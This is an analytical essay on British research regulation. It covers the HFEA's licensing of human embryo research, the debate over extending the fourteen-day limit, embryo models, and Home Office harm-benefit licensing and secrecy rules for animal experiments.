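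The HFEA is a small organisation, with 88 staff at the end of March 2026 and an operating income of £6.8 million for the year. About 85 per cent of its funding came from fees and bank interest, and the rest from the government. Research contributes almost nothing to this. In 2022–23, all but about £10,000 of the £5.8 million in fees came from charges for each cycle of fertility treatment. A research licence cost £500 or £750, which can hardly cover the time of two inspectors and a committee. Fertility patients and the NHS mainly cover the shortfall, which may be growing, because HFEA (2026) told clinics to expect a charge of £115 to £120 per IVF cycle from April 2026, up from £85 in 2023.

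This arrangement may be unfair to patients, but it protects the HFEA from financial pressure to approve research projects, since it would lose very little money by turning one down. It depends much more on clinics for its income, which fell when they carried out fewer treatment cycles in 2025–26.

It is hard to find out how much research the HFEA licenses. In its annual report, the HFEA counts active clinics and research establishments together, giving 136 for 2025–26 and 139 for the year before, so neither figure shows the number of research projects.

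### Prison, revocation or a letter

Keeping an embryo beyond the 14-day limit is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. Working on embryos without a licence is also a crime. Most laboratory failings, such as a gap in the records or an incubator without a lock, are far less serious. Inspectors deal with these through recommendations and deadlines.

If that does not work, the HFEA has few options. It can attach conditions when it grants or renews a licence, as it did with Niakan's. Once the licence is running, it can add conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it, but it cannot fine anyone. Under the Act, it can take the two milder steps only when it has grounds to revoke the licence, or suspects that it has.

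The HFEA argues that this lets bad practice go on for too long, because inspectors may have to wait until a problem is serious enough to justify closing a clinic. Closing a clinic also hurts patients in the middle of treatment there. Still, the Department of Health and Social Care's 2023 review noted that the HFEA had on occasion suspended or revoked licences for rule-breaking.

In November 2023 the HFEA asked the government for a graded set of sanctions that it could use without having grounds to revoke a licence. It also asked for the power to fine, a simpler appeals process, and more freedom to decide how often to inspect. Some respondents to its consultation feared that rich clinics would treat fines as a cost of doing business, or pass them on to patients. The HFEA replied that fines had improved compliance in other sectors, and that it wanted them in addition to its existing powers.

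Its argument is mainly about clinics, and the 2022 discussion paper explicitly left research licensing for later. The HFEA should find it easier to suspend a research laboratory than a clinic, because no one's treatment would be interrupted, but it would still need to suspect grounds for revoking the licence. Inspectors can get results by giving advice, as Scott describes, only if the people they advise believe that ignoring it will have consequences. A researcher who keeps slightly untidy records has little reason to believe that the HFEA would shut down the project.

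The HFEA is still waiting for the new powers. Its report for 2025–26 records no progress on changing the law that year.

### Plans to abolish it

Governments have twice tried to replace the HFEA. The Department of Health's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007) would have merged it with the Human Tissue Authority, which licenses the use of organs and other tissue. Parliament kept the HFEA in the law it passed the following year. In 2010 a government review of health bodies proposed to break it up. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, would have taken over much of its work, and a new regulator would have overseen research.

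The government left this plan out of its 2012 health reforms because the law on embryos was complicated and an orderly transfer would have taken a lot of work. When it consulted on a similar proposal that year, 75 per cent of respondents opposed it. They feared that the HFEA's expertise would be lost in a much larger organisation. A 2013 review recommended keeping the HFEA, and another in 2017 found no reason to change that.

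Both plans would have changed which organisation issued the licences, but scientists would still have needed one to work on embryos. The HFEA's survival is therefore better evidence that people valued a specialist regulator, and that it was troublesome to dismantle, than that the country still wanted embryo research to need a licence.

Roland Green, who led the 2023 independent review, considered and rejected abolishing the HFEA, privatising it, merging it, and moving it into the health department. He thought that its knowledge of a narrow field would be hard to rebuild elsewhere, and that a merger would save little money. He also supported its request for fines and broader powers against clinics that break the rules, provided there was published guidance and a right of appeal.

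The review drew its evidence from people who were fairly sympathetic to the HFEA. It did not include a public consultation, partly because the HFEA was already running one on changes to the law. The review team heard from eighteen people representing patients, doctors, nurses and clinics at an event the HFEA had told them about, and visited one clinic. None of the people the team interviewed wanted to move the HFEA's work to the Care Quality Commission. These people were well placed to judge whether the HFEA is competent, but not whether opponents of embryo research accept it.

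### Do the clinics crowd out the research?

Someone who cares mainly about embryo research could reasonably worry that it has become a sideline for the HFEA, which spends most of its time on fertility treatment. The HFEA's money comes from treatment, its plans for new sanctions concern treatment, and the official statistics mix treatment and research together. The 2023 review gave embryo research only a few paragraphs and treated any change to the fourteen-day limit as a matter for Parliament.

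There are good reasons to keep the two together, however. Research embryos mostly come from fertility patients, so a separate research regulator would have to rely on another body to check how clinics asked for the embryos and looked after them. In Niakan's case, it helped that the HFEA inspected both the laboratory and the clinic, because it could raise her thawing problem directly with the clinic. Embryo research is also a small field, so a regulator that did nothing else would struggle to keep a full staff of inspectors busy.

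### Does it ever refuse?

Critics often say that the HFEA hardly ever turns research down. This is difficult to check, because the HFEA does not routinely report refusals. Its annual table of work shows that three new applications and fifty renewals, for clinics and research combined, went to its licensing panels in 2025–26, but it does not show how many the panels rejected.

With so few new applications, a refusal rate would not mean much anyway. If the HFEA received three new applications a year and refused one in ten on average, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that it refused none in five years. Renewals are more common, but those applicants have already been approved once and inspected since.

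Weak projects also tend to drop out before anyone can refuse them a licence. The statutory purposes are public, so a scientist whose project does not fit any of them is unlikely to apply. Funders and ethics committees stop some other projects. Then peer reviewers and inspectors ask questions, and the applicant changes the plan or gives up. Niakan's application reached the committee with one reviewer's objection on file and no ethics approval for the new experiments. Any table of approvals would count it simply as a success, even though she had to defend her methods twice in writing and could not start the new work until she met a condition.

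A low refusal rate is consistent with a regulator that does its job well and with one that embryologists have captured, and the Niakan record contains evidence for both views. The reviewers pressed Niakan hard on how many embryos she needed and why. But the committee set aside the question of whether the experiment could work, and accepted distant medical benefits without asking how likely they were. The HFEA would be easier to judge if it published the peer reviews and the number of applications that researchers withdrew or had to change.

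Some opponents think the pattern of approvals shows a failure to respect the embryo, which they consider worse than leniency. The Warnock committee gave the embryo a "special status", which the HFEA still calls a guiding principle. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic research institute, argues that there is a "noticeable gap" between this talk of respect and a system that helps scientists to experiment on embryos. It argues that the law should have recognised the embryo as fully human and banned the research.

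The HFEA does attach practical duties to respect for the embryo's special status. Under that heading, the inspectors of Niakan's laboratory checked that each embryo had its own label, that nobody was buying embryos, and that none went to any other project. Together with the necessity test, these rules require scientists to justify and account for using a human embryo in a way they would not have to for an ordinary dish of cells. But a laboratory can meet all of these duties and still destroy every embryo by day fourteen, which is what the Anscombe Centre objects to. Its underlying objection is to the Act, and a stricter licence committee could satisfy it only by refusing every application.

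## What happened when embryo science outran the law?

When Parliament passed the 1990 Act, the only known way to make a human embryo in a laboratory was to fertilise an egg with sperm. In February 1997 the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep its scientists had cloned from an adult ewe's cell without fertilisation. It was unclear whether the HFEA would have authority over the technique if it worked in humans. Since then judges have interpreted the Act's original wording broadly, ministers have made regulations for Parliament to approve, Parliament has passed a new Act, and scientists have written a code for themselves.

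### Cloned embryos go to court

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", but a cloned embryo is created without fertilisation. The Act did ban replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg.

The government maintained that the Act covered cloned embryos anyway. Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, an anti-abortion party, challenged this in court because, if the Act did not apply, ministers would have to go back to Parliament, where his side could argue for a ban. The High Court agreed with him on 15 November 2001, so no law stopped anyone from cloning a human embryo and putting it into a woman until Parliament made that a crime nineteen days later. Cloning for research stayed unregulated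 until the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment in January 2002.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Quintavalle in March 2003. Lord Bingham held that the words about fertilisation settled when an embryo came under the Act, not how it had to be made. Parliament had wanted to control every live human embryo outside the body, and could not have meant to leave out a kind it did not know about. He compared the Act to an old law about dogs, which a court could not extend to cats but could apply to an animal that people only later came to regard as a dog.

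The case took about sixteen months from the first judgment to the last. It probably delayed little research, because no British team yet had a licence to clone human embryos. The HFEA granted the first, to a team in Newcastle, in August 2004. The ruling kept the Act working, but it depended on someone bringing a case and on cloned embryos being recognisably the same sort of thing as embryos created by fertilisation.

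### Regulations that Parliament cannot amend

The 1990 Act allowed ministers to add to the purposes that justify embryo research by regulation, which both Houses must approve but cannot amend. Ministers first used this power after American scientists grew stem cells from human embryos in 1998. These cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and researchers hoped to use them to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. None of the five purposes then in the Act covered that work, so the HFEA could not license it.

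An expert group under the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended new purposes for embryo research in August 2000. MPs approved them by 366 votes to 174 in December, and peers followed in January 2001, a little over two years after the discovery. David Alton, by then a peer, wanted a select committee to examine the ethics before the Lords decided. He lost by 212 votes to 92, but the government agreed to a committee afterwards, chaired by the Bishop of Oxford. The committee supported the change in February 2002, and the HFEA granted the first licences for stem cell work at about the same time. Two of the three purposes the HFEA later relied on in Kathy Niakan's case come from the 2001 regulations.

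Mitochondrial donation took much longer. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in these genes can cause fatal disease. Doctors can prevent a mother from passing them on by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has a little DNA from a third person, which a daughter will pass on to her own children.

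In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow this treatment by regulation. An expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the safety evidence three times between 2011 and 2014. MPs approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 in February 2015, after a ninety-minute debate, and peers approved them later that month. The HFEA waited for another safety review before it let clinics apply, and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the first eight births in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Applications have risen since then, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 19 November 2025* (2025). The HFEA must still approve each patient separately.

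The Newcastle scientists had been testing the technique on embryos under a research licence since 2005, so the slow pace delayed treatment but not research. Their laboratory work supplied much of the evidence the reviewers wanted. The wait harmed women who carried these diseases and were running out of time to have children.

### A new Act for human–animal embryos

In November 2006 teams at Newcastle and at King's College London asked the HFEA to let them replace the nuclei of cow eggs with human nuclei. They wanted stem cells for studying disease, and human eggs were scarce. The 1990 Act did not mention embryos made this way. The following month the government proposed to ban them, with room for exceptions later. Scientists and patient groups campaigned against the ban, and ministers had largely changed their minds by the time they published a draft bill in May 2007.

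A joint committee of MPs and peers examined the draft before the final bill went to the House of Lords in November. The HFEA held its own public consultation, concluded that these embryos were human enough to fall under the existing law, and licensed both teams in January 2008, while Parliament was still considering the bill. MPs rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176 that May. The new Act became law in November 2008 and came into force in October 2009, nearly three years after the first applications. It called the new entities "human admixed embryos" and put them under the same licensing system and fourteen-day limit as other embryos.

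By then the scientists were moving on. Japanese researchers had worked out how to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells, and British funders turned down the hybrid projects. The licensed work had stopped by 2011, after laboratories had used the technique for hardly longer than the two years Parliament had spent on it.

Parliament also used the 2008 Act to fix the old definitions. An embryo no longer had to come from fertilisation. The fourteen-day limit had originally run from the mixing of egg and sperm, which does not happen in cloning. It now runs from "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began" (quoted in HFEA, 2024).

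### Why embryo models escape the count

Even the new wording does not fit embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells. They hope to use the models to study miscarriage and infertility, and to test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy.

A limit in days works for ordinary embryos because they all start as a single cell and develop at roughly the same speed, so their age is a good guide to how far they have developed. Embryo models grown from stem cells have no comparable starting point and can skip the early stages. In 2020 Naomi Moris and colleagues at Cambridge grew models that, after three days, had some features of an embryo nearly three weeks old. A fourteen-day limit counted from the start of that experiment would have allowed eleven more days of growth. The primitive streak is not much help as a limit either, because a model of a later stage may never form a recognisable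 one.

The HFEA's board discussed limits for embryo models in January 2025. Its members thought a limit would have to describe a stage of development, and their scientific advisers thought different types of model would need different limits (HFEA, *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 22 January 2025*, 2025). The board agreed that a fixed limit would eventually be needed but that it was too early to choose one.

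The general view is that the Act does not apply to models at all, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethical questions in science, treats them as outside existing UK regulation. But a court that followed Lord Bingham's reasoning might decide that a sufficiently complete model was a live human embryo. Researchers would then need a licence and could be committing a crime without one. The Council warns that legal action could effectively halt the research in Britain, as a similar reading of the law did in Australia. A broad reading of "embryo" brought a new technique under control in 2003, but it might stop research on models because the Act's rules were written for something else.

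### A code without a law

In July 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, published a voluntary code for work on embryo models. Lawyers, ethicists and scientists had drafted it in little more than a year, while research continued because no law required anyone to stop. Under the code, researchers submit their projects to an oversight committee and justify how long they want to keep each model. The code forbids them to put a model into the womb of a woman or an animal.

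Ignoring the code is not an offence, though universities and funders can require scientists to follow it. If Parliament later legislates, the code could still serve as a trial run for the law, as the Voluntary Licensing Authority did for the HFEA. The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts that it could withstand a public outcry, for instance if someone grew an embryo model that might feel pain.

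The Council wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, and to ban putting a model into a womb. It also proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator conditionally approves new work, controls it tightly and learns from the results. An article in BioNews adds that the law should prohibit models capable of pain or awareness, if these ever become possible. The HFEA's board also agreed that models need some form of statutory regulation, separate from the rules for embryos, and that the law should explicitly ban transferring them to a human.

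### Reaching day thirteen

When the Warnock committee proposed the fourteen-day limit in 1984, laboratories could keep embryos alive for about seven days, according to the HFEA's 2024 paper. By 2016, teams in Britain and the United States had kept embryos alive for thirteen days, then destroyed them to stay within the rule.

A Nuffield Council workshop that year found little urgency to change the limit. Jonathan Montgomery, the council's former chair, thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. The case has since become stronger. Scientists have grown monkey embryos for twenty days or more. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed work beyond fourteen days from its list of prohibited research. It now advises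 that such work could go ahead after specialist review, where the public supports it and the law allows it.

Biologists call the period from day 14 to day 28 a "black box". Many miscarriages happen then. The heart also begins to form, and a sheet of cells folds into the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Errors at this stage can cause conditions such as spina bifida. Researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions that occur after about four weeks, but very little is available from before then.

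### Twenty-eight days, then thirty

In November 2024 the HFEA's board voted, by a clear majority but not unanimously, to recommend a fixed limit of 28 days. Members did not want projects to get the extra time automatically. They wanted researchers to explain why their work needed to go past day 14 and to ask for the shortest period necessary, according to HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024). The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had already suggested 28 days in the 1980s, and MPs had discussed it in 1988.

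The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) that the recommendation would also mean rewriting the law's primitive streak provision. Otherwise researchers would still have to stop when the streak appeared, at about two weeks, even if Parliament set a later limit.

The Nuffield Council's own review, published on 8 December 2026, found a strong case for going up to 30 days. The two extra days would give scientists more scope to study the closing of the neural tube and the early formation of organs. Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommends that Parliament set the outer limit in law and that researchers show their work is likely to benefit the public. Anyone who wanted to go beyond day 14 would also have to justify a time limit for their project, which the HFEA would make an enforceable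 condition of the licence. A team with permission for 20 days would therefore break its licence on day 21, even though the statutory limit was 30 days.

Project limits would be stricter than replacing 14 days with 30 in the Act. They would still be set in days, so inspectors could check them as easily as the present rule. But the HFEA would have to enforce them partly with sanctions it already considers too blunt.

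Warnock's committee set its limit by looking for a change in the embryo itself. Supporters of a 28-day limit can also point to such a change, the closing of the neural tube, although nobody knows whether it would happen on schedule in a dish. But much of their argument is about what scientists need. In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, Greely (2022) explicitly would base the limit on when laboratory embryos are crucial for research. He puts this at the first four or five weeks, because miscarried and aborted embryos from that period are so hard to obtain.

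This gives opponents a reason to ask where the extensions would end. The usual answer is that scientists can use donated tissue after day 28 and would have no need to go further. But the HFEA concedes in its paper that such tissue does not allow them to study how the placenta develops. It also suggests that some serious complications of pregnancy may begin with errors in the placenta between days 14 and 42. In a few years, a researcher could therefore make much the same case for a six-week limit. Parliament would not have to agree, but the possibility makes 28 or 30 days look less like a natural stopping place.

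### What the objectors say

The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, which opposes all embryo research, argues that politicians presented the original limit as a firm boundary. In LifeNews' *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026), the society's director, Michael Robinson, also asks why 36 years of research have not produced the promised cures. He points out that embryos would develop a heartbeat under the new limit.

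He is right about the heart, which begins to pump during the fourth week. The HFEA's paper is reassuring about pain, because the cells present at 28 days are only forerunners of a nervous system and coordinated nerve impulses do not appear until about 20 weeks. This matters to the many people who would draw the line at sentience, as participants did in the dialogue described in Sciencewise's *14-Day Rule for Human Embryo Research public dialogue* (2025), but not to someone who thinks that an embryo deserves protection from the start.

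Robinson's question about cures has a partial answer. The HFEA credits embryo research with helping to raise the pregnancy rate per embryo transferred among IVF patients aged 18 to 34 from 11 per cent in 1991 to 42 per cent in 2022, and with making it possible to test embryos for inherited disease. But most discoveries have come from the first seven days of development, so they are weak evidence of what scientists would learn in the fourth week. One of the HFEA's scientific advisers thought it was premature to change the rule while there was still so much to study before day 14.

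Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, objects to how the Nuffield Council reached its conclusion. She says the public heard about the benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change and have made exaggerated promises about stem cells before. She wonders whether the fourteen-day rule was ever more than "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept", since scientists asked to move it as soon as it began to restrict them. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies in effect that the decision belongs to the public, and that scientists need to see the stages at which miscarriages and congenital conditions arise. Both comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*.

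Smajdor is right about the history, since researchers' obedience to a rule that barely restricted their work did not prove that they accepted it as a moral limit. Her point about interests is also fair, but it cannot show that the benefits are unreal, because nearly all the people who know most about early embryos study them. The better test is whether researchers can explain in advance what they would learn from a project after day 14. A project-specific limit would force them to do that, provided the HFEA was willing to refuse weak answers.

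In 2023, the advisory council of France's biomedicine agency opposed any extension of the 14-day limit, partly because it was ready to let scientists grow embryo models to the equivalent of 28 days. The HFEA sees the models as a reason to extend the limit, because nobody can tell whether a model of a three-week embryo is accurate without a real one to compare it with. If the HFEA is right, scientists may have to grow some embryos past day 14 in order to use fewer later.

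### Waiting for parliamentary time

The government has not said it wants to change the limit. The House of Lords debated fertility law on 4 June 2026, six months before the Nuffield Council reported. Baroness Blake, replying for the government, said the legislative programme was too full to reform the Act in the current session. She promised to consider the options if time allowed, and did not mention the fourteen-day limit, according to Hansard (2026). Another peer, Baroness Owen, complained about the answers she had been getting. In June 2025 ministers said they would decide how to take reform forward "at the earliest opportunity", and by January 2026 they were saying that they "will decide how we might move forward".

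Two speakers addressed the limit directly. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her three children after years of fertility treatment, accepted that research up to 28 days might help patients but opposed it. She argued that an embryo's moral status is linked to its becoming an individual, which was also one of the Warnock committee's reasons for stopping at fourteen days. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, wanted a draft bill and a select committee, as there had been before the 2008 Act. Failing that, she suggested a smaller change to let ministers extend the limit by regulation.

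Lord Winston, a pioneer of IVF, by contrast called the HFEA no longer fit for purpose and thought that IVF should become a normal part of medicine, without a special regulator. He also blamed a hostile inspection for driving one of Britain's best embryologists out of the field. So even people who want new legislation disagree about whether it should give the HFEA more to do.

None of these developments surprised the HFEA. Its annual horizon-scanning meeting with researchers in July 2024 covered genetic screening of early embryos, organoids (miniature versions of organs grown from cells), AI in the IVF laboratory and attempts to rejuvenate ovaries (HFEA, 2024). That October its scientific advisers considered the fourteen-day rule, embryo models, and eggs and sperm grown from other cells. Within four months the board had agreed recommendations on all three.

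The HFEA wanted the law to say plainly that clinics may not yet use laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, and to forbid "solo parenting", in which one person supplies both the egg and the sperm. But it can only advise on such changes. It had asked for a more flexible Act in 2023, and it wanted Parliament to oversee any new freedom so that nobody could accuse it of "writing its own rules".

### Does the delay do any good?

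Supporters of the slow route can point to some successes. Parliament debated stem cells, hybrids and mitochondrial donation in public. Opponents took part in the votes they lost, so they could not say that a committee of experts had made the change without their knowledge. The delay also harmed research less than scientists often feared. Researchers at Newcastle could work on mitochondrial donation for a decade before Parliament voted to allow the treatment, and the hybrid embryos that caused so much argument turned out not to be needed.

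That defence applies to time spent on debate, but most of the delay since 2023 has been time spent waiting behind other business. The government has not published a draft bill or set up a committee to take evidence, so opponents of a longer limit have had no new opportunity to argue against it. Parliament can act quickly when it wants to, as it did with reproductive cloning in 2001.

The harm done by delay also depends on whether the law already covers a new technique. The law bans research on human embryos past day 14, and delay keeps that ban in place. This frustrates scientists, and perhaps future patients, but it cannot lead to an experiment that the public never agreed to. No law clearly covers embryo models, so delay leaves scientists free to go further each year under a code they can ignore. If Parliament has time for only one change, the case for regulating embryo models is stronger,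 even though the fourteen-day rule gets most of the attention.

Deech's suggestion would shorten the wait for a change to the fourteen-day rule. Ministers could raise the limit with a single vote in each House, as they did when they expanded the permitted research purposes in 2001. But MPs could not amend the proposal, for instance to accept 21 days instead of 30. In 1990, when MPs feared that the limit would keep rising, Kenneth Clarke reassured them by pointing to the law. Making the limit easier to change would weaken that assurance.

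## How does Britain license experiments on animals?

The Home Office can license an animal experiment that takes an hour or a year, and that causes anything from a pinprick to severe suffering, if it thinks the expected benefit justifies the harm. British law has no equivalent for animals of the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, so licensing decisions depend almost entirely on how officials make that judgement, which outsiders have little chance to observe.

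The Cruelty to Animals Act 1876 required anyone who did painful experiments on live vertebrates to hold a licence from the Home Secretary. It mainly licensed people rather than projects. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 replaced it, and made officials weigh the harm of each programme of work against its benefit before it began. The 1986 Act now protects octopuses, squid and their relatives, as well as every living vertebrate except humans. It covers the breeding of genetically altered animals and any scientific procedure that may hurt an animal at least as much as a properly given injection.

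### Three licences

Experiments on animals in Britain require three licences, for the person, the project and the place. The personal licence at first allows its holder to work only under supervision. The project licence lists the procedures the team may use. At the end of 2024 there were 134 licensed establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 personal licences, according to the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the Home Office team that runs the system in England, Scotland and Wales.

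A project application goes first to the establishment's animal welfare and ethical review body, a committee that includes scientists and the staff responsible for the animals' care. Its members know the laboratory well, but many work for the applicant's employer. A Home Office inspector then assesses the application, normally within 40 working days.

The most difficult cases also go to the Animals in Science Committee, an independent advisory body. These include severe experiments on dogs, cats, horses or monkeys, and projects that raise new or contentious issues. The committee can only advise. The decision is the Home Secretary's, though officials make it in practice. At the HFEA, by contrast, a committee that includes lay members makes the decision.

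### Weighing one experiment

Suppose a university team wants to test whether a new compound slows the growth of pancreatic tumours in mice. The Act allows experiments aimed at treating disease, so the inspector next considers three principles, the 3Rs: replacement, reduction and refinement.

Replacement means that the team must not use animals if another method would answer the question well enough. The team could, and probably should, start by testing the compound on tumour cells in a dish. But a dish of cells has no immune system and no liver to break down the compound, so the team can argue that it will eventually need mice.

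Reduction means using the fewest animals that will still give a reliable answer. To compare two groups by the usual statistical standards, a team needs roughly 16/*d*² animals in each, where *d* is the expected difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the normal spread among animals). If the team expects a difference of one standard deviation, it needs 16 treated mice and 16 untreated ones. Using only ten mice in total would spare 22, but the ten would suffer for very little because the experiment would probably miss a real effect.

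Refinement means causing each animal as little suffering as possible. The team can give pain relief and set a humane endpoint, such as a tumour size at which staff must kill the mouse. The inspector grades how much each procedure is likely to hurt. Implanting a tumour under anaesthetic, with good pain relief afterwards, would usually be graded moderate, while leaving the mice until they needed help to eat would be graded severe.

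These principles can conflict. If the team kills the mice earlier, the mice suffer less, but the tumours have less time to grow, so the difference between the groups is smaller. If that difference halves and the spread stays the same, the team needs 64 mice in each group, or 128 in total instead of 32. The regulation unit accepts that a project may use more animals so that each suffers less. The inspector cannot use a formula to decide whether moderate suffering for 128 mice is better than severe suffering for 32.

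The benefit is even harder to estimate. The inspector has to consider who would gain from the research, how much, and how likely they are to gain. Pancreatic cancer kills most of the people who get it, so an effective drug would be extremely valuable, but most compounds that work in mice fail in patients. In basic research, which accounts for over half of experiments, the immediate benefit is knowledge, and any treatment may be decades away.

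Finally, the inspector must decide whether the expected outcome justifies the harm. There is no agreed way to weigh a mouse's pain against a patient's extra months of life, so two careful inspectors could disagree. The Home Office tries to keep decisions consistent by using a standard assessment form and a policy for referring cases internally, both in its advice note *Harm Benefit Analysis*.

Consistent decisions do not address the objection that inspectors give animals too little weight. Emma Grange of the campaign group Cruelty Free International calls the test "essentially an ethical assessment" and wants the public and MPs to influence how officials apply it. *Upper Tribunal says secrecy around UK animal experiments is unlawful* (Gibson, 2026) also quotes her as saying that the Home Office grants far too many licences. Her first point is strong whatever the right number of licences is,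 because an inspector's training as a vet does not determine how much weight a mouse's suffering should get.

### How much suffering there is

Scientists carried out 2.54 million procedures on animals in Great Britain in 2025, the fewest in any year under the 1986 Act, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). Of these, 1.22 million involved only creating and breeding genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million were experiments, mostly on mice. After each procedure, the laboratory reports how much the animal suffered.

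| Severity | What it means | Share of experiments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-threshold | Less than the harm of an injection | 17.2% |
| Non-recovery | The animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes | 4% |
| Mild | Slight or brief suffering | 49% |
| Moderate | A significant disturbance, but not life-threatening | 28.9% |
| Severe | A major departure from normal health and well-being | 1.3% |

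The share of experiments classed as severe fell from 3.4 per cent in 2024 to 1.3 per cent a year later, which is still about 17,000 experiments. The fall could be due to a few large projects ending as easily as to gentler methods.

Summaries of these figures can make the experiments look milder than they are. *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (Hobson, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of procedures were mild or sub-threshold. It was written for Understanding Animal Research, which promotes openness about animal research and defends it. The figure is correct for all procedures, but these include breeding, most of which produces animals that look and behave normally. For experiments alone, the figure is about 66 per cent.

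### A policy that changed in secret

The Home Office does not license experiments on great apes, such as chimpanzees. In 1998 it also stopped allowing animal tests of whether cosmetics were safe for consumers. But the cosmetics ban was a policy, which ministers can change without going to Parliament.

In 2019 the Home Office relaxed its ban on testing cosmetics ingredients on animals and began to license some tests again. Separate rules on chemicals, known as REACH, can require animal tests as a last resort to protect factory workers and the environment, even when the chemical is used only in cosmetics. Cruelty Free International challenged the change in the High Court and lost on 5 May 2023. *Home Office Reinstates Animal Testing Ban for Cosmetics Ingredients* (2023), by the animal law group A-LAW, explains that the judge, Mr Justice Linden, nevertheless rejected the government's argument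 that the law had forced it to relax the ban. Ministers were therefore free to restore the ban, and did so twelve days later. The BBC's *Animal tests for makeup ingredients allowed* reports that the judge also thought it "regrettable" that nobody had told the public about the 2019 change.

The Home Office recorded no tests in 2025 on chemicals meant only for cosmetics, so the restored ban appears to be working. But for about four years, the actual policy had differed from the one the public knew about. The HFEA could not have done the same with the fourteen-day limit, because that limit is set by statute.

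### Reasons that officials may not disclose

On the day the ban returned, Cruelty Free International asked the Home Office how it had weighed harm against benefit when it granted the cosmetics licences. The Home Office withheld much of the answer under section 24 of the 1986 Act. Under this section, officials can be imprisoned for up to two years for disclosing information they have reason to believe an applicant gave in confidence.

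For each project licence, the Home Office publishes an anonymous summary of the project's aims, expected benefits and likely effects on the animals. The applicant supplies this information. The summary does not include the Home Office's reasons for granting the licence, whereas the HFEA's minutes of the Niakan decision include the committee's reasons.

The Home Office argues that secrecy protects trade secrets, encourages applicants to be frank, and keeps scientists safe from attack. In the Upper Tribunal's *Cruelty Free International v Information Commissioner and Home Office* (2026), three judges accepted all of these aims but found a blanket ban on disclosure excessive, because it covered even trivial information and information that the applicant would now be happy to release. The campaigners wanted to know how a public authority had used its power, and had not asked for anything about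 individual scientists. The judges held that refusing their request violated their right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Cruelty Free International still did not get the documents. The judges could not interpret section 24 in a way that allowed disclosure, and their tribunal has no power to declare an Act incompatible with the Convention. The campaigners expect the case to go to the Court of Appeal. Ministers could end the dispute sooner by asking Parliament to amend the section, which the government in 2014 described as incompatible with its policy on openness. In June 2026 the government said the section was still under review.

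Research organisations have voluntarily become more open. In 2014 many of them signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, promising to explain when, how and why they use animals. The ten largest users now publish their own annual figures. The University of Cambridge calculates that together they carried out 1,347,667 procedures in 2025, over half the national total.

In *Freedom of Information and Animal Experiments* (2023), David Thomas, a solicitor who has acted for Cruelty Free International, accuses many researchers of confusing "transparency with propaganda" because they prefer describing the value of their work to having it scrutinised. He says that Newcastle University spent £250,000 on legal fees in a failed attempt to withhold information about brain research on macaques. That case began before the concordat, and universities publish much more now. But they cannot publish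 the Home Office's reasoning on its behalf, so the concordat does not fill the most important gap.

### Twelve inspectors

At the end of 2024 the regulation unit had the equivalent of about twelve full-time inspectors, of whom eight assessed licences and four worked on compliance. The eight granted 472 new project licences that year, or nearly 60 each, and the unit also approved 905 changes to existing ones.

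Until 2021 each establishment had an assigned inspector. The unit then separated licensing from compliance and replaced its old inspections with audits, which focus on whether an establishment has good systems for obeying the law. The change may reduce the risk of capture, since an inspector who visits the same scientists for years can grow too close to them. Inspectors also know less about each establishment as a result. In 2024 the unit audited 68 establishments. Most audits took a single day, and ten were unannounced.

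The unit confirmed 146 breaches of the rules in 2024. Establishments reported 101 of them voluntarily. Another 36 came to light through reports that scientists must send when an experiment goes beyond the limits in its licence, and only four through audits. In 110 cases an inspector gave advice and took no further action. The toughest remedy was a compliance notice, which the unit issued twice.

The number of animals involved in breaches, which campaigners often cite, is a poor measure of suffering. The 2024 total was 22,204, but 15,577 of those animals were affected by faulty temperature and humidity controls at one site, and only five of them came to any real harm. Across all the cases that year, the unit counted 189 animals that suffered more than brief, mild distress. A single case can also distort the trend. In 2023 the total was 154,094, and Cruelty Free International's *Huge increase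 in reported number of animals harmed* traced most of the rise to one incident.

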